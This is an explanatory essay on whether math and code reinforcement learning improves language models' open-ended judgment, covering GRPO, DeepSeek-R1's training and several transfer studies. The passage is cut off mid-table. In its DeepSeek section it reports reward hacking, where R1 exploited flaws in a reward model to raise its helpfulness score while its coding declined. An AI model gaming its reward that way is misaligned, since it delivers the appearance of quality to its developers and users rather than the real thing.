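# Whether reasoning gains from math and code reinforcement learning transfer to open-ended judgment

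## How models are trained on checkable problems, and what counts as open-ended judgment

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program (a verifier) marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The problems are usually math questions with a known final answer or coding tasks with a set of tests. OpenAI announced its model o1 in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and most large developers soon adopted the same approach. These systems, called reasoning models, write a long chain of thought (intermediate text) before the final answer.

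Much of what people ask of a language model has no such check, because an essay, a meal plan, a company strategy or advice about a job offer can be good in many different ways. Researchers disagree about whether training on mathematics and code also improves this work. Some regard reasoning as a general skill that carries over, some think the gains stay close to the training problems, and others think a model gets better at whatever its reward measured. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how developers build reasoning models, because RLVR is only one of several kinds of training they use.

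### From text prediction to reward

Training begins with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions.

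The conventional next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers to questions, token by token. People may write the examples, or another model may, in which case the procedure is called distillation. Either way, the model learns by imitation, so its results depend on the quality and variety of the examples.

Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and can then give any answer a score, with no reference answer to compare it with. The language model trains to raise that score. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set out the aims of RLHF and RLVR in a common notation:

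- RLHF: maximise E[ r(x, y) ]
- RLVR: maximise E[ 1{y = y\*} ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's response, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. In RLHF, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, which can be any number. In RLVR, the bracketed term is 1 when the response matches the reference answer y\* and 0 when it does not. For code, developers usually run tests instead of comparing the response with a reference answer. In RLVR, the model conventionally writes a chain of thought z before y, and the check ignores z. Developers can also ask for a chain of thought in RLHF and score the final response with the reward model.

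*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, illustrates the difference with two prompts. The first is a request to explain opportunity cost. Scoring the response means weighing its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, with only people's preferences as a guide. The second is a request for the sum of all primes below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

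Lambert and his colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024), where it was the last stage of training, after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. They had first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but dropped that name because a programming task has many correct solutions rather than a single true answer, though a program can still check them.

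### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. The previous standard algorithm, PPO, needs an additional network to estimate how much reward the model should expect at each point. GRPO removes that network and instead compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose the model answers one mathematics problem eight times, and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. With k correct answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or 0.433. Each answer then receives an advantage, its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

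- each right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The eight advantages sum to zero. The algorithm applies +1.73 to every token of the two right answers, which raises their probability in that context. It applies −0.58 to every token of the six wrong answers, which lowers theirs. A clipping rule limits the effect of any single update, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

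The model learns from a group only when some of its answers are right and others are wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with 0/1 rewards the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is zero if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, about two in three groups of eight will contain only wrong answers. Across a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight that are all right or all wrong at 44 per cent. Later variants change the arithmetic but not what the verifier checks. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation (the advantages above become +0.75 and −0.25), and DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

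This signal doesn't measure style, relevance or tact. The two right answers both receive +1.73, even if one is a clear explanation and the other rambles and switches between languages before reaching the same number. An elegant argument that reaches the wrong answer because of a sign error receives −0.58, the same as gibberish. The chain of thought earns no reward of its own either. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) models thinking as actions that bring no reward and leave the outside world unchanged. It proves that a step of policy improvement will select such an action only if it moves the model into a state from which it already does better, so whether thinking appears depends largely on what the starting model can do.

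If RLVR on mathematics improves a model's essays, it must do so by reinforcing something that correct solutions and good essays have in common, such as a habit of checking a claim before building on it.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek has described its training procedure in unusual detail, first in a preprint and then in the peer-reviewed *Nature* article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The account covers two models, and the difference between them matters for any argument about transfer.

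DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. A fixed template required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to lengthen them.

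The revised preprint by the same team, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the problems used in the reasoning part of its reinforcement learning: about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The paper also suggests that the method worked on a raw base model because the pre-training text contained so much mathematics and code that the model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning only had to select the good ones.

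R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, its output was hard to read, and Guo and colleagues report that its narrow training left it weak at writing and open-domain questions. DeepSeek-R1 was their remedy. They started again from the base model and put it through four stages:

1. *Cold start.* The team gathered a few thousand worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. Most began as R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a conversational first-person style.
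2. *First reinforcement learning stage.* This repeated the R1-Zero method with an added reward for staying in one language, measured as the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. The extra reward slightly lowered performance, and the team accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
3. *Second supervised stage.* The model from stage two generated many solutions, and the team kept the correct ones, about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, among them writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
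4. *Second reinforcement learning stage.* Verifiable problems continued for all 1,700 steps. In the last 400 the team added general requests, which reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Guo and colleagues kept the last stage short because, with more steps, the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. Its helpfulness score kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell. They conclude more generally that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks "remains an open challenge".

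The helpfulness preferences that shaped R1's manner also came largely from a language model rather than from people. To build the reward model's training set, the team had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs on which its preference was clear.

### Why a finished model's scores cannot show transfer

The finished R1 was trained directly on the skills that people later tested for transfer. One published example from its supervised data is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", with a chain of thought about rhyme scheme and the finished poem. The questions in its final preference stage included creative writing, editing and role-play. If R1 writes a better poem than an ordinary chat model, the cause may be its math training, the example poems or the preference rewards, and testing only the finished model cannot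 show which. But DeepSeek published scores after each stage, so it is possible to see what each one changed.

Much less is public about how o1 was trained. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, says that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that performance kept improving with more of this training and more time to think when answering. It does not name the algorithm, the training problems or the source of reward. Outside observers, including Lambert, have identified o1 with RLVR, which is plausible, but the announcement does not confirm it. The announcement does show that training went beyond mathematics, since OpenAI also taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI also said that it could not train user preferences onto the chain of thought if the text was to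 stay useful for monitoring.

Lambert writes that reasoning models in general "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". A deployed reasoning model therefore differs from its predecessor in its preference data and supervised examples as well as its verifiable training, and often in its base model too. Comparing the two can show that one writes or plans better than the other, but to attribute the difference to RLVR, a researcher needs two versions of one model that differ only in verifiable training. Outside the AI labs, such pairs exist mainly for small open models.

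### Degrees of checkability

The division between checkable and uncheckable tasks is a useful simplification, but DeepSeek had to make some of its problems checkable. The team left mathematical proofs out of the reinforcement learning data because their correctness is hard to determine, and kept questions whose answer is a number or an expression. It lacked the original tests for many contest problems in its supervised data, so it had a model write test cases and kept those that distinguished known correct programs from known faulty ones. In the second supervised stage, it included some questions that could not be graded by a rule, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare each answer with a reference.

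A check also covers only what its author put into it. The code example in Lambert's textbook is a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, with three tests. The sample solution calls itself twice at every step, so it would take impractically long on an input of 100. It still passes all three tests and earns the full reward, because none of the tests measures speed.

Four tasks show how the difficulty grows.

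A program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language. But most mathematicians write proofs in prose, which an expert has to read. Experts usually agree in the end, but their time is expensive, and a reward that depends on them arrives slowly.

A forecast about an event a year away can be checked objectively, but only once the year has passed. If a model gives the event a 70 per cent chance, a scoring rule can then compare that forecast with the outcome. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the two, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49 if the event doesn't happen, where zero is perfect. It takes a long run of forecasts to separate skill from luck, because events with a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

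The results of a business plan are an unreliable measure of its quality. A good plan can fail in a recession, a poor one can succeed because a competitor collapsed, and nobody sees what the rejected plan would have earned. Investors and managers can judge a plan when it is proposed, but they will often disagree.

If a user asks for an eight-line poem that ends in "was tentacles all along", a program can check the length and the ending, but those are the least important parts of the request. No later event settles whether the poem is good. That depends on the opinions of readers, who can disagree without being mistaken.

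An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no agreed automatic check. Open-ended judgment is choosing well among the options on such a task, where people or later events determine how good the choice was. Writing a business plan or a poem clearly qualifies. A forecast is a borderline case because it has one eventual answer, but nothing can grade it when the model makes it, and deciding which evidence to weigh takes the same kind of judgment as advice or strategy. Many real tasks have both checkable and open-ended parts. For example, a database can confirm the cases cited in a legal memorandum, but it can't confirm that the recommended course of action is a good one.

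When a task has no known correct answer, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. This makes a poem easy to grade, but the grade is still a judgment rather than a comparison with a known answer. The judge is biased toward some kinds of answers, and a model can learn during training to produce them.

### Three questions about transfer

Transfer is improvement on a kind of task that was not among the training problems. Writers on the subject often argue past one another because the word can stand for an answer to any of these questions:

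- Does an untrained task improve at all?
- How large is the improvement compared with what training directly on that task would bring?
- Does the improvement carry the model beyond human level?

A gain from transfer can be compared with the model's earlier score, with the gain from direct training, or with human performance. Suppose a panel of readers gives a model's essays an average of 40 points out of 100, and the same model scores 45 after RLVR on mathematics. A copy of the original model trained on essays instead, with a reward model to score them, reaches 60. Transfer has occurred, but it is a quarter of the gain from direct training (5 points against 20). The 5 points give some support to the view that reasoning is a general skill, but a developer who wants better essays will still train on essays. If good human essayists average 80 with the same panel, both models fall well short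 of them, and neither result supports claims of superhuman writing.

To show that transfer exists, a study needs to compare a model before and after training that added only verifiable problems. To measure how large the transfer is relative to the gain from direct training, it needs a second model trained directly on the task, from the same starting point and with a similar budget. To support a claim about human-level performance, it needs human work done under the same conditions, and either judges who can recognise work better than the best people produce or outcomes that would reveal it.

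The human-data ceiling is a supposed limit on models trained only on human text or human judgment. Such a model might match the people who supplied its training signal but not go far beyond them. Guo and colleagues claim that this limit applies to imitation, where performance is "inherently capped" by human examples. They expect reinforcement learning to surpass human ability on any task that a verifier can mark.

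## The view that reasoning is a general skill and carries over

On this view, mathematics and code are practice material for a general skill. A model that works through thousands of hard problems learns to break a task into parts, check its work, give up on a failing approach and compare alternatives. People do the same things when they plan a product launch or decide whether to take a job. If a model keeps these habits outside mathematics and code, training with verifiable rewards should also improve its work on tasks that can't be graded automatically.

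### The habits that training rewards

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied four such habits: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (dropping an approach after finding an error), subgoal setting (dividing a problem into manageable steps), and backward chaining (working back from the desired result).

The test was Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model that chains backward might start from 32 = 8 × 4 and set the subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers. A model that tries 30 + 4 can verify that 34 misses the target, then backtrack.

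In one experiment, two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only about 30. Before the training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked, which Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if it appears in some successful attempts, so there was little to strengthen in Llama.

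To find out whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every example reached a wrong answer but still showed the right habits. With examples of the same length filled with placeholder text, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so extra room to think was not enough by itself. The team also got Llama to match Qwen by continuing its pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected and rewritten to bring out the habits.

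The result with wrong answers is the most encouraging one for the general-skill view because it separates reasoning habits from knowledge of the subject. But Gandhi and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same puzzle, so the experiments don't show that the habits transfer to other tasks. When Llama had seen examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. A player can solve Countdown without subgoals by trying one combination after another, but planning a product launch requires them. Gandhi and colleagues expect their principle to extend to other domains, but they say the useful habits probably depend on the task, and they leave creative writing as an open question.

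### What o1's developers and Anthropic claim

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded after o1's release, three of the model's developers discussed how far its reasoning would generalise. Brown said that earlier game-playing programs also did better with longer to think, but each used a method suited to its own game. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, relied on a form of search that does not work for poker. o1 thinks in ordinary text, so it can apply the same process to many subjects. Akkaya had read many of o1's chains of thought on mathematics, in which it would hit an obstacle, back up and try something else. She said it gave her hope that she could imagine this process generalising beyond mathematics, but she did not know whether it would.

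Brown also said that longer thinking helps most when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce, as with a Sudoku puzzle. It does not help someone who has forgotten the capital of Bhutan. He thought that science and mathematics problems tend to resemble Sudoku, and that this largely explained o1's strength in them. It is less clear whether open-ended tasks do. People can often tell which of two business plans is better even if they could write neither, but much less reliably than they could check a Sudoku grid.

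Lightman was more doubtful. A good product manager has to come up with ideas and then get an organisation to act on them, and he could not say whether that was reasoning or a different kind of creativity. He expected more thinking time to help o1 with what it already did well, but found it harder to predict whether it would help with its weak subjects, which he said included creative writing.

More recent evidence on judgment comes from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic examined sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session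 had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50 per cent here does not mean that the model has better judgment than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, researchers would have to go wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions for the model's suggestions to be preferred half the time. The comparison between models is more informative, although each percentage has a sampling error of about 4 points and the judge comes from the same family as the models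 it judged.

Anthropic gives two readings of its evidence. The conservative reading assumes that Claude never acquires good research taste, meaning the ability to choose problems that matter and recognise dead ends. AI development would still accelerate, because people would set the direction while Claude did nearly everything else. On the less conservative reading, research taste is an ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Anthropic notes that every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. It also concedes that today's training methods may not produce the judgment needed to choose problems. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected to Anthropic's argument.

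The conservative reading requires no transfer, so only the less conservative one supports the general-skill view. Even on that reading, the rise from 51 to 64 per cent may not come from transfer, since Anthropic may also have trained its later models directly on research work.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer under more controlled conditions in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first compared each of more than 20 published reasoning models with the model it was trained from. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (science, code, planning and medical questions) and non-reasoning (conversation, common sense and following instructions).

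A model's training method predicted its results better than its size or family did. All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning for which the paper gives transfer scores got worse overall on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10.7 to 57.0 while its instruction-following score fell from 83.8 to 59.8.

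Different starting points weaken the audit's comparison of methods. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from chat models, which already followed instructions well and could get much worse at it. All six reinforcement learning models started from base models, which had more room to improve.

In the controlled study, Huan and colleagues removed this difference by using the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem, 140 training steps and a reward for the correct answer. For fine-tuning they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solve the problems, and they kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They trained one model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which include a long chain of thought, and another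 on its shorter non-thinking answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its fine-tuned column shows the model trained on long chains of thought.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Relative change with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | +45% |
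| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | +21% |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +35% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | +37% |
| ACPBench (planning, multiple choice) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | +511% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | +7% |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | +182% |
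| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | +14% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all twelve test scores. The fine-tuned model made similar gains on three of the four mathematics tests, but its scores fell on programming and on every non-reasoning test. The study's best evidence that reasoning is a general skill is that training on mathematics alone added 10.9 points on programming problems and 15.1 on graduate science questions.

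### Recomputing the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues sum up transfer in a single number, the Transferability Index. For each test they take the change in score and divide it by the base model's score. They average these relative changes within each group of tests, then divide the result by the average for mathematics:

- ΔR(group) = average over the group's tests of (new score − base score) / base score
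- Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics)

A value of 100 means the other group improved as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative value means the other group got worse.

The reinforcement learning model's average relative gain is 175.9 per cent in mathematics and 51.6 per cent in the non-reasoning group. The index is therefore 51.6 / 175.9 × 100, or 29.3, which matches the published value. Most of the non-reasoning gain comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the group's average gain is 8.16 per cent and the index is about 4.6.

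A single test, ACPBench, also dominates the other-reasoning group. The index calculated from the table's scores is 83.9, although the paper reports 79.6. Without ACPBench, the calculated index falls to 15.0. The paper also reports an average score of 60.0 for this group, but the four scores average 51.0.

The fine-tuned model's published index for other reasoning is 68.6, which may be a copying error because its ACPBench score is also 68.6. Recalculating the index from the model's scores gives 85.7, slightly above the reinforcement learning model's index. Without ACPBench, which is an outlier, the index is about −0.5 for the fine-tuned model and 15.0 for the reinforcement learning model. Excluding ACPBench therefore makes the estimated transfer much smaller but strengthens the case that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation.

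The index behaves this way because a relative change becomes very large when the base score is low. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3. That model got slightly worse at following instructions and at common sense about time. Percentage points are easier to interpret. In the controlled study, reinforcement learning added an average of about 4 points on the three non-reasoning tests other than CoQA.

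The low base scores may be misleading. ACPBench questions are multiple choice, and a model guessing at random among four options would score 25 per cent. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7, which suggests that the scoring software could not read many of its answers. As a base model, it may have kept writing past the answer or never picked an option. Training that rewards only a final answer in the right place could teach it to give one and stop. All three trained models scored between 65 and 70 on ACPBench, which is consistent with each having simply learned to answer in the expected form.

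The released chat version of Qwen3-14B gives further evidence of this effect. Huan and colleagues tested it with its thinking mode off and on, and turning thinking on lowered its score from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA and from 70.7 to 5.5 on HaluEval. Both tests used the same network, so it cannot have lost its ability to read a passage. The fine-tuned model in the table had also learned to produce long chains of thought, so part of the damage the study attributes to supervised fine-tuning is probably a matter of format too. Giving the base model a few examples of the expected answer format before each test would help separate better reasoning from better formatting.

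Format explains the science result less convincingly. The base model already scored 42.6 per cent on GPQA, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it was evidently giving readable answers to many of the questions.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Huan and colleagues looked for its cause by measuring how much each kind of training had changed the model.

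One measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as their predictions differ. On a set of mathematics problems, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.372 for the model fine-tuned on short answers. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 and 0.283. The team also had the base model rank each token that the trained models wrote. Tokens from the reinforcement learning model were on average about one place lower in the base model's ranking, while those from the model fine-tuned on short answers were more than ten places lower.

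One of the paper's examples is a request for a resignation email. The reinforcement learning model wrote the email, and only 14 of its tokens differed from the base model's first choice. The model fine-tuned on long chains of thought began to discuss what the user wanted, then produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens.

A third measure fits less well. The team compressed the models' internal activations to two dimensions and measured how far the average had moved. On non-reasoning tests, it moved almost as far with reinforcement learning (36.9) as with fine-tuning on long chains of thought (38.2), although the two models' average scores were 53.2 and 21.1 respectively.

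Huan and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, which confounds their comparison of the two methods. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) dealt with this problem by training dozens of versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new task and keeping old skills. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed when the model learned a new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

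Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, so each update shifts probability among answers it already tends to give. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on text from another source, which may be very unlike its own. They illustrated this with a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits, where any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Reinforcement learning let the classifier keep whichever correct labels it already favoured, while supervised fine-tuning made it copy an arbitrary choice of them. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this simple setting and 71 per cent in the language models.

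They then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the classifier's original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly finds that supervised fine-tuning of language models can avoid much of the forgetting if the model keeps generating fresh training text as it learns. This is called on-policy training. Huan and colleagues have since moved toward this view, and the conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* credits transfer to on-policy training, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning.

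These findings weaken one argument for the general-skill view. Much of the wide gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in the table may come from on-policy training doing less damage to existing abilities, which makes the gap weaker evidence that rewards teach reasoning while imitation teaches only surface patterns. A model that stays close to its starting point will keep abilities such as writing a polite email, but that doesn't explain why those abilities would improve. On the instruction-following prompts, where the reinforcement learning model had hardly moved from the base model, its score rose by 0.8 points, which is within sampling error for a test of about 500 prompts.

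### What accuracy scores leave out

Huan and colleagues scored every test by accuracy, which is the main limit of their study. The questions they call "non-reasoning" need little deliberation, but each still has an answer or a requirement that a program can check. IFEval can check whether a resignation email contains a title in the requested brackets, but not whether the email is gracious or whether resigning is a good idea. Even the planning test is multiple choice. The study provides evidence of transfer from mathematics to science and programming, but it does not test open-ended judgment.

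Supporters of the general-skill view can reply that a missing test counts against neither side. They can also point out that Huan and colleagues trained a mid-sized model for only 140 steps on one subject, while large developers train for much longer and on many kinds of problem. Brown's condition gives them a way to explain uneven results. If thinking helps most when good answers are easy to recognise, training on mathematics should help a model more with a project plan that contains a hidden contradiction than with a poem. This version of the view is more plausible than the claim that reasoning helps with everything, but it implies smaller gains on tasks where the model cannot tell good work from bad.

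*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) did measure open-ended work, and found transfer mainly in the other direction, from chat to mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. Open-ended tasks improved only with a reward model, and training with a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts were. Supporters can reasonably reply that the experiments used small models with their thinking mode off, which left little room for checking and backtracking. A fairer test would let a model think at length both before and after training on mathematics alone, and have people compare its plans and essays without knowing which version wrote them.

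## The view that gains stay close to the training problems

On this view, a model improves at the problems it practises and at closely similar ones. Training on mathematics may help with programming, because both require precise, step-by-step work, but it does little to improve the model's essays or business plans. A developer who wants better strategy or advice from the model has to find a way to train it on those tasks.

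### What a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the best-known case for this view in November 2025. He argued that ordinary software can automate a task if a programmer can specify it, while a neural network can also learn tasks that nobody knows how to specify, if it can practise them. In the post, which Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that practice requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). A mathematics problem meets all three conditions, but a merger negotiation meets none because it happens once, takes months and leaves the parties disagreeing about who did well.

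Without such an environment, progress has to come from imitation or from what Karpathy calls the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", in the copy of his post at MarketNews. He expects mathematics, code and other puzzle-like tasks to advance quickly, possibly past the best experts. He expects creative work, strategy and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with common sense to lag, which gives progress a "jagged" frontier. His list of verifiable tasks also includes maximising the time people spend watching videos. A program can count the minutes without measuring the videos' quality, so a task can be verifiable in his sense and still have no right answer.

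The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports an example Karpathy gave in 2026. OpenAI's free voice mode mishandles simple questions, while its paid coding model can spend an hour restructuring a large body of code. But Willison notes that the voice mode runs on a model from the GPT-4o era, so the example compares an old model with a new one and is weak evidence of how far training on code improves anything else. Developers may also put more work into coding because businesses pay for it, which would produce the same gap even if transfer were strong.

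In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers what weak transfer would mean for ordinary jobs. One of his examples is recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides that a particular laboratory prepares in its own way. Building a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's version of the task would cost more than it saved. Workers do a hundred such tasks a day, and the tasks change daily, so Patel thinks no fixed set of trained skills can automate even one job.

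In June 2026, Toby Ord claimed that tasks without a verifier improve notably less than tasks with one, and that they may plateau at a lower level. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 at programming and 40 at strategy. If strategy follows the same curve as programming a few years behind, it will also reach 80, which is roughly what Anthropic's less conservative reading assumes about research taste. If strategy levels off at 55, more of the same training won't raise it to 80. The scores so far could look alike in both cases, because the curves separate clearly only as the lower one flattens.

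Ord (2025) had already suggested a mechanism that could produce such a plateau. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer chains of thought productively, with a smaller improvement at any fixed length. If so, performance on a task will stop improving once extra thinking stops helping, which could happen sooner for a poem than for a proof.

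### Eighteen published models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested this view on 18 open models. They compared each model with the version it was trained from, using 16 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables). The developers had disclosed which subjects the reinforcement learning covered, so Hu and colleagues could sort the tests by whether they fell inside or outside each model's training domains. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points inside those domains and fell by 3.19 points outside them. For 13 of the 18 models, the change in accuracy was more favorable inside the training domains than outside.

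Results varied widely among the models behind these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domains they were trained on, so they had no gain to transfer. Most of the average gain inside the training domains comes from two models in one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30.1 and 25.0 points. Without them, the average is −0.2.

Those two gains are probably not improvements in reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the family's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.5 per cent on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, while its 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.3. The larger model can hardly have been that much worse at programming, so the scoring software probably failed to parse its answers. The same problem can produce false losses. The model Skywork-o1 fell from 64.2 to 7.1 per cent on TabFact, a true-or-false test, which is far below the roughly 50 per cent that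 guessing would score.

The method of averaging matters as well. For each model, Hu and colleagues weight the tests by size:

- average change = Σ (questions × runs × change in accuracy) / Σ (questions × runs)

The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, which trained on code, improved on six of the nine tests outside code. If each test counts equally, its average change is a gain of 14.1 points. The published average is a loss of 23.3 points because it gives more weight to LegalBench, a large collection of legal questions on which the model's score fell from 61.7 to 17.5.

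The median change, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, still supports the narrow view, at +1.7 points inside the training domains and −2.5 outside. But this part of the study cannot show why, since the models differ in their algorithms, data and starting points.

### One small model trained three ways

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating R1. One copy trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems and a third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. Each copy trained with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0 for one pass through its data (625 steps). The table gives the starting accuracy in per cent and each copy's change in points.

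| Test | Start | Trained on math | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
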